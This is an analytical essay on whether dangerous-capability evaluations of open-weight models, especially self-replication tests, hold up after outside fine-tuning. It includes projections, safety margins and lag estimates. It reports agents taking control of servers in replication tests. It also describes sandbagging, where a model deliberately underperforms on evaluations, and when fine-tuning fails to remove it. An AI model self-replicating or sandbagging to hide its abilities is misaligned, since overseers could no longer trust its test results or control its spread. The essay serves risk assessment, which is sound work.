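No published study appears to have tested the same open-weight model on RepliBench, or on a similar self-replication task, before and after outside fine-tuning. Air and colleagues compared successive Alibaba releases, which may differ in much more than their final training. The closest evidence on dangerous tasks is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which covered biology and cybersecurity.

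In the absence of a direct measurement, the gains on ordinary agent benchmarks allow a rough projection. Fine-tuning raised the log-odds of success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by about 0.6 for Qwen3.5-27B and 1.5 for the older Qwen3-32B. If a dangerous-capability score responded in the same way, the success rate p would rise to p′, where

log-odds(p′) = log-odds(p) + g

and g is 0.6 or 1.5.

| Success rate before fine-tuning | After a gain of 0.6 | After a gain of 1.5 |
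|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 9% | 19% |
| 20% | 31% | 53% |
| 3%, the limit after 100 failures | 5% | 12% |
| 26%, the limit after 10 failures | 39% | 61% |

A score of exactly zero has no finite log-odds, so the last two rows start from the highest success rate consistent with the failures and are worst cases rather than predictions. Ten failed attempts leave more uncertainty than fine-tuning does. The model's true rate before fine-tuning could be anywhere from zero to 26%, and a log-odds gain of 0.6 raises that upper limit by only 13 points.

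Fine-tuning could bring larger gains on tasks with several steps if it improved each step. In the four-milestone DeepMind task, the forty failures are just about compatible with an agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time. If it kept its progress, such an agent would finish the task within ten attempts only 0.8% of the time. A gain of 0.6 at every milestone would raise this to 5%, and a gain of 1.5 would raise it to 36%. These figures may exaggerate the effect, because the benchmark gains were measured on whole tasks rather than individual steps.

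The projection could also be too high because it treats 5% as the model's chance on every task. If the model always solves one task in twenty and has no chance on the other nineteen, improving its general habits will leave the score at 5%. This is most likely when the tasks need technical knowledge that the model lacks. Harness problems also inflated some of the benchmark gains, so there will be less to gain if the developer fixed those problems before testing. Outsiders can download thousands of ordinary terminal runs to train on, but examples of self-replication or attacks on defended networks are scarce and harder to check automatically. For gpt-oss, even training aimed at security barely raised the score.

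However, both gains came from training for general terminal work. Someone who wanted one dangerous skill could train for that skill alone, and narrow training has sometimes produced much larger gains, as it did for function calling. The failures that Air and colleagues recorded after the break-in also look like the kind that general training reduces. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate fell most when one agent handed the work to another. The first agent took control of the server in 64% of runs, but the second found the model files in only 26%.

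An inexpensive experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Other researchers can get the weights of Nemotron-Terminal, OpenThoughts-Agent and the Qwen model both started from. Testing all three on the same self-replication milestones would show whether gains from terminal training carry over, without training a model for a dangerous purpose.

### Whose effort the test has to match

Even a fine-tuning experiment measures only what one team achieved. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, examines when such a result can serve as an upper limit. It treats the testers as stand-ins for the people who might misuse the model, so the limit is valid if the testers are at least as capable as those people. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists who might try to use a model.

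This comparison works when the model and the available methods stay the same. After a release, methods keep improving, and Redwood doubts that any developer could assemble a team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. It suggests forecasting improvements or repeating the test as methods advance. Repeated testing controls the risk only while the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can then respond to a worrying result. Once the weights are public, the developer can't remove a danger that a later test reveals.

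Qwen3.5-27B's best published score was still rising eight months after release, which supports the concern about timing. Better harnesses also raise scores. AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's harness and raised its score on a set of security tasks by nearly 10 points. With the improved harness, the model reached a 25% success rate using about 13% as many tokens.

Redwood's argument leaves room for some optimism about testing what weak attackers could do. Testers can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so a well-staffed team can keep up with what such a person could do. But the team has to be able to repeat its tests, because a test done before release can't include methods that researchers publish a year later.

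The kind of fine-tuning also matters. Redwood points out that models sometimes do best with strategies that differ from people's, so training on human demonstrations may not bring out their full ability. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. Reinforcement learning can find such strategies, but it may miss good ones when there are too many possibilities to try.

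A model could also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood expects fine-tuning to remove this fairly easily if the model also underperforms on the training tasks, since the change required is simple. Fine-tuning may not work if the model underperforms only on a few especially important tasks that are in the test but not in training. AISI has shown that models can sandbag when told to, but it had not detected any intentional sandbagging during its tests.

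### Newer releases may matter more

There is a good argument that developers should worry less about post-release gains, because people who want a more capable model can often do better by downloading a new one than by improving an old one, as the Qwen models showed on terminal tasks. In the self-replication tests by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took control of the server in 81% of runs, compared with 36% for its predecessor of the same size. The odds of success were more than seven times as high, whereas the largest fine-tuning gain on Terminal-Bench 2.0 used in the projection multiplied the odds by 4.4. The samples are small and the tasks differ, but the new release cost its users nothing and required no expertise.

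Open-weight models have also stayed close to the best closed ones:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, based the first estimate on an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points on that index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the newest open models were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and the lag was shorter than the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025. The October estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, names GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight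 model on cybersecurity. That estimate doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown since July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

The true gap may be larger than the four months measured by Epoch's general index. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones that developers can't train for, and concludes that the public ones underestimate the lag by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index had the same bias, the gap would be seven or eight months. Open models may also be further behind on the hardest tasks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British and American government institutes tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on developing attacks against flaws in the Chrome browser. The model didn't refuse to help, and it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models.

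If a lag of four to eight months continues, an older model's low score will soon be a poor guide to what attackers can do, whether or not anyone fine-tunes that model. Fine-tuning a model well behind the best open-weight models adds to the overall danger only if the model then surpasses them or gains a skill they lack.

The argument is much weaker for the leading open-weight model in a field. When Z.AI published GLM-5.3, attackers had no better open-weight alternative for cybersecurity, so any gain from fine-tuning it would have extended what they could do. People can also fine-tune new releases, as they did with Qwen3.5-27B. The lag estimates compare models as their developers released them, so a fine-tuned open model could be closer to the closed frontier in a particular skill than the table suggests.

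New releases therefore seem to have raised general agent ability more than fine-tuning of older ones by outside developers, at least for the Qwen models. This is a reason to prioritize testing the strongest releases and to fine-tune them during the tests, but it doesn't make their scores without fine-tuning any more reliable.

### Margins, fine-tuned test versions and retesting

Redwood accepts that elicitation can be imperfect if developers leave a safety margin large enough to cover the error. The projection gives one way to set it. Suppose a developer considers a 20% success rate unacceptable after fine-tuning and expects a log-odds gain of g. The highest acceptable rate before fine-tuning, p₀, is then given by

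log-odds(p₀) = log-odds(20%) − g.

| Assumed gain | Highest acceptable rate before fine-tuning | Attempts needed, if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 24 |
| 1.5 | 5% | 56 |

The last column gives the number of failures that would rule out a higher rate at 95% confidence. Allowing for the larger gain takes four times as many attempts as ignoring fine-tuning, but that number is still feasible for many tasks. Choosing g is difficult because gains on ordinary benchmarks range from almost nothing to more than 1.5, and no one has measured a gain for self-replication.

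Some companies test general skills for early signs of dangerous ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's policy of testing its most advanced models for reasoning, planning, tool use, advanced software engineering and other "leading indicators" of high-risk capabilities. A model that does well on these but badly on a dangerous task deserves a closer look, because it may need only a little specialised training. A low agent score is less reassuring, since scores before tuning can be a poor guide to how much agent training will help. Qwen3-32B, for example, started with a much lower terminal score than Qwen3.5-27B but gained more from training.

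Testing a fine-tuned version, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Tse and colleagues recommend, lets a developer measure the gain from fine-tuning instead of assuming it. The developer still needs a margin, though a smaller one, because outsiders may achieve a larger gain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that attackers might put much more effort into defeating safeguards than Google DeepMind's testers do, so the company gives its testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. In a fine-tuning test, the developer could similarly use a better teacher model or better training data than outsiders have, which would anticipate some of the improvements that become public after release.

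Of the three remedies, only retesting can account for methods nobody foresaw. Once the weights are public, though, a bad result can only inform other decisions, such as whether to release the next model and how urgently to strengthen defences. AISI calls the time between learning of a capability and malicious actors being able to use it an "adaptation buffer". Retesting open-weight models with each new public fine-tuning method could give defenders some of that time, but only if testers find the danger before attackers do.

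All three remedies depend on someone treating the capability as a reason to delay or restrict a release. Two leading companies have moved away from treating self-replication this way. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first listed autonomous replication in its Responsible Scaling Policy as a threshold for stronger safeguards, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category in its Preparedness Framework, so it no longer determines whether the company can release a model.
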